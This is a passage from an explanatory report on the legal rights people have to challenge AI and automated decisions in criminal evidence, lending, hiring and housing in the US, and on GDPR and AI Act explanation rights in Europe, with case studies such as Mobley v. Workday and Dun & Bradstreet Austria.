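| Expert needed to establish reliability? | Not expressly | Ordinarily, though other proof may suffice in exceptional cases |
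| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court can accept without proof |
| Advance notice to the other side | Not in the rule itself | Required |

A proposed explanatory note to the revised rule tells judges to ask whether the system's training data fit the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless an expert can show through validation that the system's error rate is low.

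Supporters say judges need the rule now. At the committee's May 2026 meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing AI output offered without an expert. She contrasted a program that copies a phone's contents, which may not need an expert, with an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers relationships, which does need one. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows, Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* (2026) also endorses the rule, because parties could otherwise use AI to avoid the tests that human experts face.

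The Department of Justice would prefer no new rule. Its representative said that the problem had not yet arisen in court and that judges could already require an expert. The American Bar Association calls the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a conservative legal group, objected that "machine-generated" could cover any computer printout, a problem that the revision tries to fix. The group's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) also warns that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. It fears that a rule on how to admit AI output without an expert will encourage lawyers to try it. Andrea Roth, a law professor who has advised the committee, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive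 Votes*. Her answer is a stronger defence of the revised version, which normally requires an expert.

Jeffrey Bellin, another law professor, points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. The committee thinks the present hearsay rule is a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's proposal would at least make the officer's claim about ChatGPT inadmissible by default.

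The committee received 59 written comments on the published rule. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to delay publishing the revised text and to discuss it with technologists and litigators at an autumn conference. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

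Rule 707, if it passed, would do little for defendants like most of those described here. The federal evidence rules don't apply to sentencing, where the court considered Loomis's score, or to applications for arrest warrants. The rule also wouldn't cover face recognition used only to find a suspect, because prosecutors wouldn't be offering its output as evidence at trial. It would matter most when prosecutors wanted to present a program's conclusion directly to a jury.

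### Validation, secrecy and guilty pleas

Software companies often reply that nobody needs to read their code, because a laboratory can run the program on samples whose true answer it knows and count the mistakes. They are partly right. A low error rate on thousands of realistic samples is better evidence of reliability than an expert's opinion of the code, and few jurors could follow an argument about programming. *Pickett* concerned whether the program was reliable enough to admit, and validation studies are clearly relevant to that question.

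But a study supports a result only if it tested similar evidence. A DNA program that does well on clean samples from two people may do badly on a faint mixture from four, and a face-recognition program that does well on passport photographs may do badly on grainy video. Studies can also miss faults that appear only in unusual cases. In 2016, a judge in a federal case in New York gave the defence access to the code of the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program that the city's crime laboratory had validated and used for years. The defence expert, Nathan Adams, found a function that dropped some data from the calculation without any notice to the user. The laboratory said this did not affect the program's reliability, but outsiders could not have judged that claim without knowing the function existed.

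In the same case, a protective order kept Adams from telling other defendants what he had found until the court lifted the order in 2017, at ProPublica's request. Such an order lets one defendant test a program, but others whose cases may depend on the same fault have to start again. A court could reduce this problem by allowing experts to report faults to the court and to lawyers in other cases without publishing the code.

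Most defendants never reach a hearing on machine-generated evidence. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court noted that guilty pleas account for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. Someone in jail who can go home sooner by pleading guilty has a strong reason not to spend months arguing over software, even if the match is wrong. The law also does not guarantee that defendants will see the relevant evidence before they decide. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require prosecutors to disclose material for challenging their witnesses before a plea agreement. The Court left open whether they must disclose evidence of innocence by then. A ranked list that places other people above the defendant, like the one in Miles's case, could fall into either category, and a defendant who pleads guilty before receiving it may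 never learn that it exists.

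## What can rejected applicants in the United States find out?

A lender, employer or landlord can turn an applicant down without proving anything. Federal law entitles rejected borrowers to a short list of reasons and gives them a way to correct their credit reports. Rejected job applicants often get only a form email. Neither group can easily show that a rejection was wrong, partly because the organisation that rejected them usually doesn't know whether it was wrong either.

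### The missing outcomes

A lender can see which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid, so it can't easily tell how good its model is. Suppose it accepts 800 of 1,000 applicants, and 40 of the 800, or 5%, default. Its records would look the same whether all 200 people it refused would have defaulted, which would make the model excellent, or only ten would have. In the second case, the default rate among those refused would also be 5%, and the lender could have done as well by choosing applicants at random.

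Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. If the model wrongly rates seasonal workers as poor risks, the lender turns them away, and its next model will have few repaid loans from seasonal workers to learn from. The lender can look up whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, but those loans had different terms, and applicants who found another lender were probably better risks than those who didn't.

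The most direct test is to lend to a random sample of the people the model would refuse. If the lender does this with 20 of the 200 and 14 repay, about 140 of the 200 would probably have repaid. With so few loans, though, the true number could be from about 100 to 170. The test is expensive. If each repaid loan earns $500 and each default costs $5,000, the lender loses $23,000 on the 20 loans.

At those prices, the lender loses money on anyone whose risk of default is above one in eleven. Lending to 100 people with a 15% risk would lose money, although 85 of them would repay.

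Employers know even less. A company that hires one of 300 applicants never sees how the other 299 would have done the job, and may not have a clear measure of how well the new hire is doing.

### What a refusal notice reveals

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to tell a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the rejection or how to ask for them. The reasons must accurately describe what the lender actually considered.

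The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender relied on a *consumer report*, a file about a person that a reporting company compiles and sells. The lender must name the company and, if it used a credit score, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. Credit Plainly's *Adverse Action Notice* (2026), a consumer guide, explains that the applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute what is in it.

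Suppose a lender's AI model turns down a nurse who wants to borrow $10,000. Her adverse action notice might contain these lines:

| Line in the notice | What she can check | What she can't check |
|---|---|---|
| "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" | Whether she gave the right income on her application | What income would have been enough |
| "Length of employment" | Her start date | How much it counted against her, and why |
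| Credit score: 640, on a scale of 300 to 850 | The credit report behind it | The calculation, and the score the lender wanted |
| Main factor lowering the score: late payments | Each late payment, against her bank statements | What her score would be without them |
| Name of the credit reporting company | Whether the file is hers and is accurate | Data the lender got elsewhere |

Federal law doesn't require the lender to say that it used AI or how close she came to approval. She also can't tell whether the reasons it gave were the real ones. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, considered a similar case in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). It concluded that a lender is probably breaking the law if its algorithm refuses people because of their profession but the lender gives insufficient income as the reason.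 If that had happened to the nurse, her notice would look the same.

The credit report is the part of a loan decision that a rejected applicant can check best. If it lists a card payment as missed and her bank statements prove she made it, she can dispute the entry. The reporting company must normally investigate within 30 days, and must correct or delete any disputed entry it can't confirm. But the lender doesn't have to reconsider the loan, so she would have to apply again to find out whether the mistake had caused the rejection.

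Investigations can also go wrong. An Illinois woman says three credit reporting agencies kept reporting a growing debt after her card issuer had credited back her late fees and interest. In January, a federal judge refused to dismiss her claim that the agencies had not investigated properly, according to Orrick's *District court allows consumer credit reporting lawsuit to proceed* (2026).

Some data never passes through a reporting company. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that a borrower's rights over rental history depend on how the lender obtained it. If the lender bought it from a reporting company, the borrower can dispute it with that company. If a landlord supplied it directly, the borrower can ask the lender what kind of information it used, but no reporting company has a duty to investigate.

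### Federal guidance on AI in lending

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB published two circulars explaining that lenders who use complex AI models must still give accurate, specific reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with circulars on scores used in hiring and on investigating credit-report disputes.

The circulars imposed no duties of their own, so lenders must still give applicants the same reasons as before. Regulation B and its official commentary remain in force. The commentary requires a lender to disclose the actual reason for a rejection, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to repaying a loan. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of them to the rules on giving reasons.

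One of those changes does affect rejected applicants. It removed from the regulation the principle of *disparate impact*, under which a lender can be liable for a neutral policy that disproportionately excludes one group without good justification. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. An AI model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and a single applicant can't see a pattern that appears only across thousands of decisions.

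Bank supervisors have issued two newer, nonbinding documents. In April 2026 three agencies replaced their guidance on how banks should test and manage models, and rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance covers conventional AI models but not generative AI or AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. One of the agencies said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", as quoted in regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

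In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining their use of "super intelligence", its term for AI in general. The framework covers credit decisions but sets no enforceable standards and does not change banks' legal duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Better Markets, which campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objects that the framework fails to address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

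Outsiders looking for such patterns also have less information. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing consumers' written accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

### Workday, Eightfold and job applicants

Most American employers don't have to give rejected applicants a reason. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software, and none of them hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 later joined the suit. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs and almost never got an interview.

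In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), a federal court in California allowed the plaintiffs to notify other older applicants and invite them to join the age claim. Workday had argued that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers and that the applicants' qualifications varied. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the court thought these differences didn't matter yet, because the shared injury was losing the chance to compete "on equal footing with other candidates".

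Applicants who might join the lawsuit against Workday had no way of knowing whether AI had screened them. In July 2025 the court ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on its HiredScore AI features. Under the notice plan, people needed to know only that they were over 40 when they applied for a job through Workday. An independent administrator would check whether the employer had used the AI features. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb.

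The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's AI failed to recommend the people who joined the case. According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a ruling on 6 March 2026 about parts of their latest complaint changed little. The case was still pending in late April, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) notes, and the court had not decided whether the tools discriminate.

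Private lawsuits matter more here because the federal employment regulator, the EEOC, had not itself sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The agency had, however, supported Mobley at an earlier stage of Mobley's lawsuit.

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are trying another route to get access for job applicants. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, whose customers include Microsoft and Chevron. According to *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, they allege that Eightfold secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that they also accuse the company of using data scraped from online sources, including social media.

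They argue that these profiles are consumer reports. If so, employers would need an applicant's permission to obtain one and would have to give the applicant a copy before using it to reject them. The applicant could also dispute errors with Eightfold. Kistler told the New York Times, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue", as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026).

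Eightfold asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss the case. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that it only makes software employers use internally to analyse what applicants have given them. That argument is weaker if Eightfold adds information from outside the employer's own files, because it then looks more like a company that compiles reports on people. If the plaintiffs lose this point, the Fair Credit Reporting Act won't give them a right to see their profiles. By late April the case had moved to federal court, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

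### The SafeRent settlement

Tenant-screening companies are already subject to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but a report can show a tenant her score without showing how the company reached it. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher that would pay much of the rent. Her previous landlord said she had paid on time. SafeRent, the prospective landlord's screening service, scored her 324, but she needed 443. The management company told her that it didn't accept appeals and couldn't override the result.

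Louis and others sued, arguing that the score gave too much weight to credit history, ignored the value of vouchers and so discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, and a judge approved the settlement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not recommend that landlords accept or decline voucher holders. It also accepted limits on scoring them unless an independent organisation validates the score.

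This should help other voucher holders, because landlords will have to look at their actual records. But the case ended before any court ruled on whether the score was accurate or discriminatory, and the settlement doesn't entitle tenants to see how SafeRent calculated the score.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers who screen candidates with an automated tool to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

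*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if a tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. The city defines substantial assistance narrowly, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. An outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

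City officials also had little success in telling them apart. An audit that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025 found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The city was relying on complaints from candidates, who were unlikely to complain about a tool they did not know about. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

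Even a perfectly enforced audit wouldn't tell a candidate whether their own rejection was wrong. The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, 50 of each are qualified, and two tools each select 50 men and 50 women:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified men selected | 50 | 10 |
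| Qualified women selected | 50 | 10 |
| Qualified people rejected | 0 | 80 |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both tools get a perfect ratio, but Tool B rejects 80 qualified people. A poor ratio wouldn't show whether a particular person was wrongly rejected either. If a tool selected 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio would be 0.6, which is a good reason to investigate, but some of the 70 rejected women would have been unqualified. Outsiders can add to audits by testing a tool with altered applications. Audits can expose unfairness that no applicant could see alone, but a rejected person still needs the facts of their own case.

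### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, delayed it until June 2026, and replaced it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). California's rules on automated decision-making technology, made under its privacy law, also apply from 1 January 2027.

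Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two:

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Those whose output is more than a trivial factor and affects the decision | Those that decide without meaningful human involvement |
| Notice before use | That the organisation uses such a tool; a prominent public notice is enough | Also what data affects the output, how the business uses it and how to opt out |
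| Access after a decision | The tool's role, and personal data used | How the tool processed the person's data, its output and how the business used it |
| Correction | Factual errors, but not scores, predictions or opinions | No specific right in these rules, though the privacy law has a general one |
| Appeal | Human review, where commercially reasonable | An opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions |

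California's rules provide more information, but to fewer people. An employer can avoid them by having someone who understands the AI's output consider it with other relevant information and make the final decision. The right to opt out or appeal also doesn't apply to some hiring and admissions tools that assess only ability and don't unlawfully discriminate. Many rejected borrowers will gain little because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that banks collect.

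Colorado's law covers more decisions, including those on insurance and public benefits. After a rejection, the organisation has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and doesn't simply default to the system's output (Holland & Knight, 2026). Such a review would have helped Louis, whose landlord said it couldn't override the score.

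The state attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes how the rules treat employers who say a person made the decision. If a recruiter saw a candidate's AI score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score affected the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence that the recruiter independently examined substantial other information and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. Evidence that the employer sometimes departed from the AI's output also counts.

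An applicant who asks for a review should get confirmation within 10 days and a result within 45, and the reviewer can't use AI to help. Applicants can't sue under the law because only the attorney general can enforce it, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in xAI's case.

The right to correct data also has a gap. The nurse can have a wrong start date for her job corrected, but if the date is right and the model gives it far too much weight, she has no factual error to correct and has to persuade a reviewer instead. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the draft rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a person can't use a review properly without knowing the grounds for the decision.

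### Cost and gaming

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed much of Colorado's draft rules. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that some requirements were infeasible, that the state had published no cost estimate, and that final rules would arrive too late for companies to prepare. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to prepare. Technology and banking groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

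Reviewing hiring decisions could take employers a substantial amount of time. If 1,000 people apply for one job, a tenth of the 999 rejected ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the employer spends about 50 hours on a single vacancy. A successful review may not help the applicant much either, since someone else may have the job by then, whereas a lender can usually still make the loan. Colorado has partly accepted the concern about the burden on companies by requiring review only where it is commercially reasonable, and the rules set out when a company may decline, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

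Employers and lenders also worry that applicants will game their models. Suppose people who apply for loans late at night default more often, and a lender's model uses this to predict defaults. If the lender discloses it, applicants will switch to the morning, and the model will lose a useful signal without anyone becoming a safer borrower. Job applicants can similarly fill a CV with keywords they think the software scores highly. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a model's exact weights, but a weaker one against giving people reasons. Someone who pays off a debt after a refusal does become a safer borrower, and lenders have had to disclose their reasons for decades. A lender can also show the nurse which late payments and job dates it had on file without revealing its formula.

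## What do European and British laws let a person see and contest?

If the nurse had applied for her loan in Ireland or Germany, she could have asked the lender for a copy of all the data it held about her. If nobody had been meaningfully involved in the decision, she could also have asked how the system reached it and demanded that a person review it. These rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which covers employers, landlords and public bodies as well as banks. The strongest of them apply only to a *solely automated decision*, one made without meaningful human involvement, but in most of the cases described so far, the organisation could point to a person who had signed, saved or approved something.

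### The rights in the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application or an online job application. An organisation may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

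If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, so the protection for someone refused a benefit can vary between countries. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

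Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation whether it holds data about them and get a copy, normally free and within a month. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether it makes solely automated decisions about them, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide the same information about automated decisions without being asked. In principle, the nurse would have known about the system before it refused her.

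None of this entitles her to the loan. The reviewer may listen to her and refuse again, and she would then have to complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

People have a right to a copy of their data whether or not it was processed automatically. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a patient was entitled to a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. A patient whose record contains a false diagnosis can use the same right, whether a doctor or an AI scribe wrote the entry.

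### The word "solely"

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 240 applications a day, and a clerk confirms every one. In an eight-hour day, the clerk has two minutes for each. If the bank can classify these refusals as human decisions, its customers lose the protection of Article 22 and the explanation that goes with it.

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token human review does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. But an applicant who gets a refusal signed by a bank clerk cannot see the bank's evidence of how long the clerk spent on it or how often the clerk disagrees with the software.

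The law used to leave a further gap when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. A German bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the weights as a trade secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so under SCHUFA's argument neither company would have had to explain the calculation in detail.

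The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. People therefore keep the protection even when the final decision is made by a bank clerk who nearly always follows the score, and the agency that understands the score has to answer for it.

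The Court didn't say how strong the influence has to be. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the score clearly guides its decisions. If it refuses 60 of them after looking at their income and savings, the score's influence is less clear. An applicant knows only about their own refusal, and would need the bank's figures to know which situation they are in.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

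The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the fullest account of what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with an Austrian woman, called CK in the judgment. The company said that an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found she wasn't creditworthy.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her any more. In October 2019 a federal court ruled for CK. The agency had given her a score and said it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which was not enough for her to understand how it had assessed her. The score also made no sense, because it showed very good credit.

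The ruling was final and enforceable, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. The Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), Vienna's administrative court, reports that the city authorities refused her request to enforce it on the ground that the agency had already said enough. The court pointed out that an enforcing authority cannot overrule a final judgment in this way. The court could itself impose a penalty for each day the agency failed to comply, but first it had to specify exactly what the agency must do. It appointed a university professor to work this out.

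The professor drew up a minimum list, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required everything on it. The table compares the list with the Court of Justice's answer.

| Expert's minimum | What CK could do with it | Position after the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Her data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | Correct mistakes | She must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and can get a copy to check |
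| The mathematical formula | Have someone redo the calculation | A complex formula alone is not an adequate explanation, and the agency need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm |
| The value she received for each factor | See what hurt her score | Not listed as a requirement, but the agency must explain how it used her data to get the result |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | See how close she was to a different value | Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough |
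| Other people's scores from six months before and after hers, under the same formula | Check that the agency had really used that formula for her | Not ordered; a court or authority decides on access to other people's data |

The ranges would help a person understand her score. If the formula gave four points to people aged 25 to 34 and seven to people aged 35 to 44, a woman of 34 would learn that being a year older would have raised her score. She could learn the same from a plain sentence, the kind of explanation the Court of Justice preferred.

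On 27 February 2025, the Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The complexity of a system does not excuse an organisation from explaining it. The Court reasoned that people who don't understand a decision can't use their right to contest it.

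The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case. If the agency had sent the phone company a different assessment from the one it showed her, she could get a copy of the one the company received. The agency would also have to explain how it reached that assessment and why the two differed.

The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check that the agency was telling the truth. The Court of Justice required a true explanation but did not give her the means to test it. A plain account suits most people better than a formula, but an expert acting for CK could have tested the formula and compared it with other people's scores. With only the plain account, she has to trust the agency or persuade an authority to investigate.

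Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

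This arrangement differs from the protective orders in American criminal cases, which let a defendant's own expert inspect the code. CK wouldn't have to pay for an expert, but she might never see the evidence that decides her case. The arrangement also works only if the authority can judge the material, and the Vienna court had needed a professor to help it decide what to ask for.

The judgment sent the case back to Vienna more than five years after the federal court had ruled for CK, and no later decision in her case appears to have been published. The judgment did change what other credit agencies had to do. In a letter to the industry's trade body on 11 March 2025, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough, and that the answer had to concern the individual's own case. Agencies claiming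 secrecy would have to show the authority the material, and could be fined for failing to answer properly.

### Getting an answer in practice

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, coordinated a survey in which 1,185 organisations described how they handled access requests in 2024. Two-thirds of the participating authorities rated compliance from average to high. However, the organisations were reporting on their own practice to a regulator, and most access requests are simpler than CK's. A company can answer a simple request by exporting the customer's file, but it must understand a score to explain it.

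People may need luck to discover and contest an automated decision. A customer in Austria applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which used scores from the credit agency KSV1870. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), reconstructed the process and found that no human had been involved. It decided that KSV1870 had broken Article 22 of the GDPR by calculating and sending the score, and had failed to tell the customer about the automated decision and its logic. noyb (2025), the privacy group that brought the complaint, reports that both companies must now explain their decisions, and that KSV1870 may not carry out such checks on this customer again without consent.

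The speed of the rejection was a clue that no person had made the decision. If the supplier had programmed its system to send refusals the next morning, the customer would have had less reason to suspect that it was automated.

Another Austrian asked a credit agency for an explanation in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier, as such companies do when deciding whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court thought it was enough that the score could play a decisive part in such decisions. On 11 June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that ruling. Article 15(1)(h) applies only if an automated decision was actually made and significantly affected the man, and the lower court had not established that one had.

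The argument for this limit is that agencies answer huge numbers of queries, many of which change nothing for the customer, and explaining each one individually would be expensive. But a customer may not know that a decision was made. An online shop can leave "pay by invoice" off the list of options without refusing anything. The shop knows whether the score was the reason, but the agency that calculated it may not. More than five years after his request, the man still had no final ruling on whether he was owed an explanation.

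Regulators can also punish companies for explaining automated decisions poorly. Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit and failed to explain the rejections properly. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the commissioner's summary of the year's fines, notes that the company accepted the fine and that its efforts to improve its process had considerably reduced the amount. A fine like this should help the company's future customers more than those it had already rejected.

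Platform workers have used access requests to challenge the loss of their work. Uber accused several drivers in Britain and Portugal of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers get their data. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, and a court accepted this in 2021. But in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the decisions counted as solely automated, because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic.

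In related cases, the same court ruled that drivers for Uber and its rival Ola were entitled to explanations of automated decisions about which rides they got and what they earned. It rejected the companies' attempts to withhold the explanations as trade secrets. The drivers had the advantage of suing together, with an organisation that understood the data, and could compare how the companies treated them.

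Even so, Uber did not give the dismissed drivers an adequate explanation. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for this. CK also had an enforceable ruling, but nobody had yet fined Dun & Bradstreet for ignoring it.

An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, gives platform workers more rights. A human must make any decision to close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and for a review with a written answer within two weeks. Because these duties apply even when the system only supported a decision, a company can't avoid them by adding a human reviewer.

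### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also avoids the word "solely". It covers people affected by a decision that an organisation made "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human made the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

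The systems are those listed in an annex to the Act, except safety components for infrastructure such as roads and power supplies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage and some uses by police and courts.

Many patients would get nothing from it. The list does not include AI scribes or software that reads scans. For life and health insurance, the list covers only assessing risk and setting prices, so a private insurer's prediction of when a patient should leave a nursing home appears to fall outside it. The list does cover a public authority's decision on eligibility for healthcare.

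Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but no right to have the decision reviewed or reversed. They can complain under Article 85 to the authority that supervises AI systems, or challenge the decision under another law. Breaches of Article 86 are not on the Act's list of offences that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although countries can set their own penalties. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the explanations must be good enough for people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone whose case is decided solely by automated means would normally use the GDPR.

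Under Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A job applicant in the EU would not have to guess from the time of a rejection email whether software had screened them. Deployers who break this rule face fines.

### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

The two articles were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the Act's duties. It moved most of Chapter III, which contains Article 26, to 2 December 2027 for the listed systems. The postponement doesn't mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the general starting date didn't move.

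| Provision | Date in the amended Act |
|---|---|
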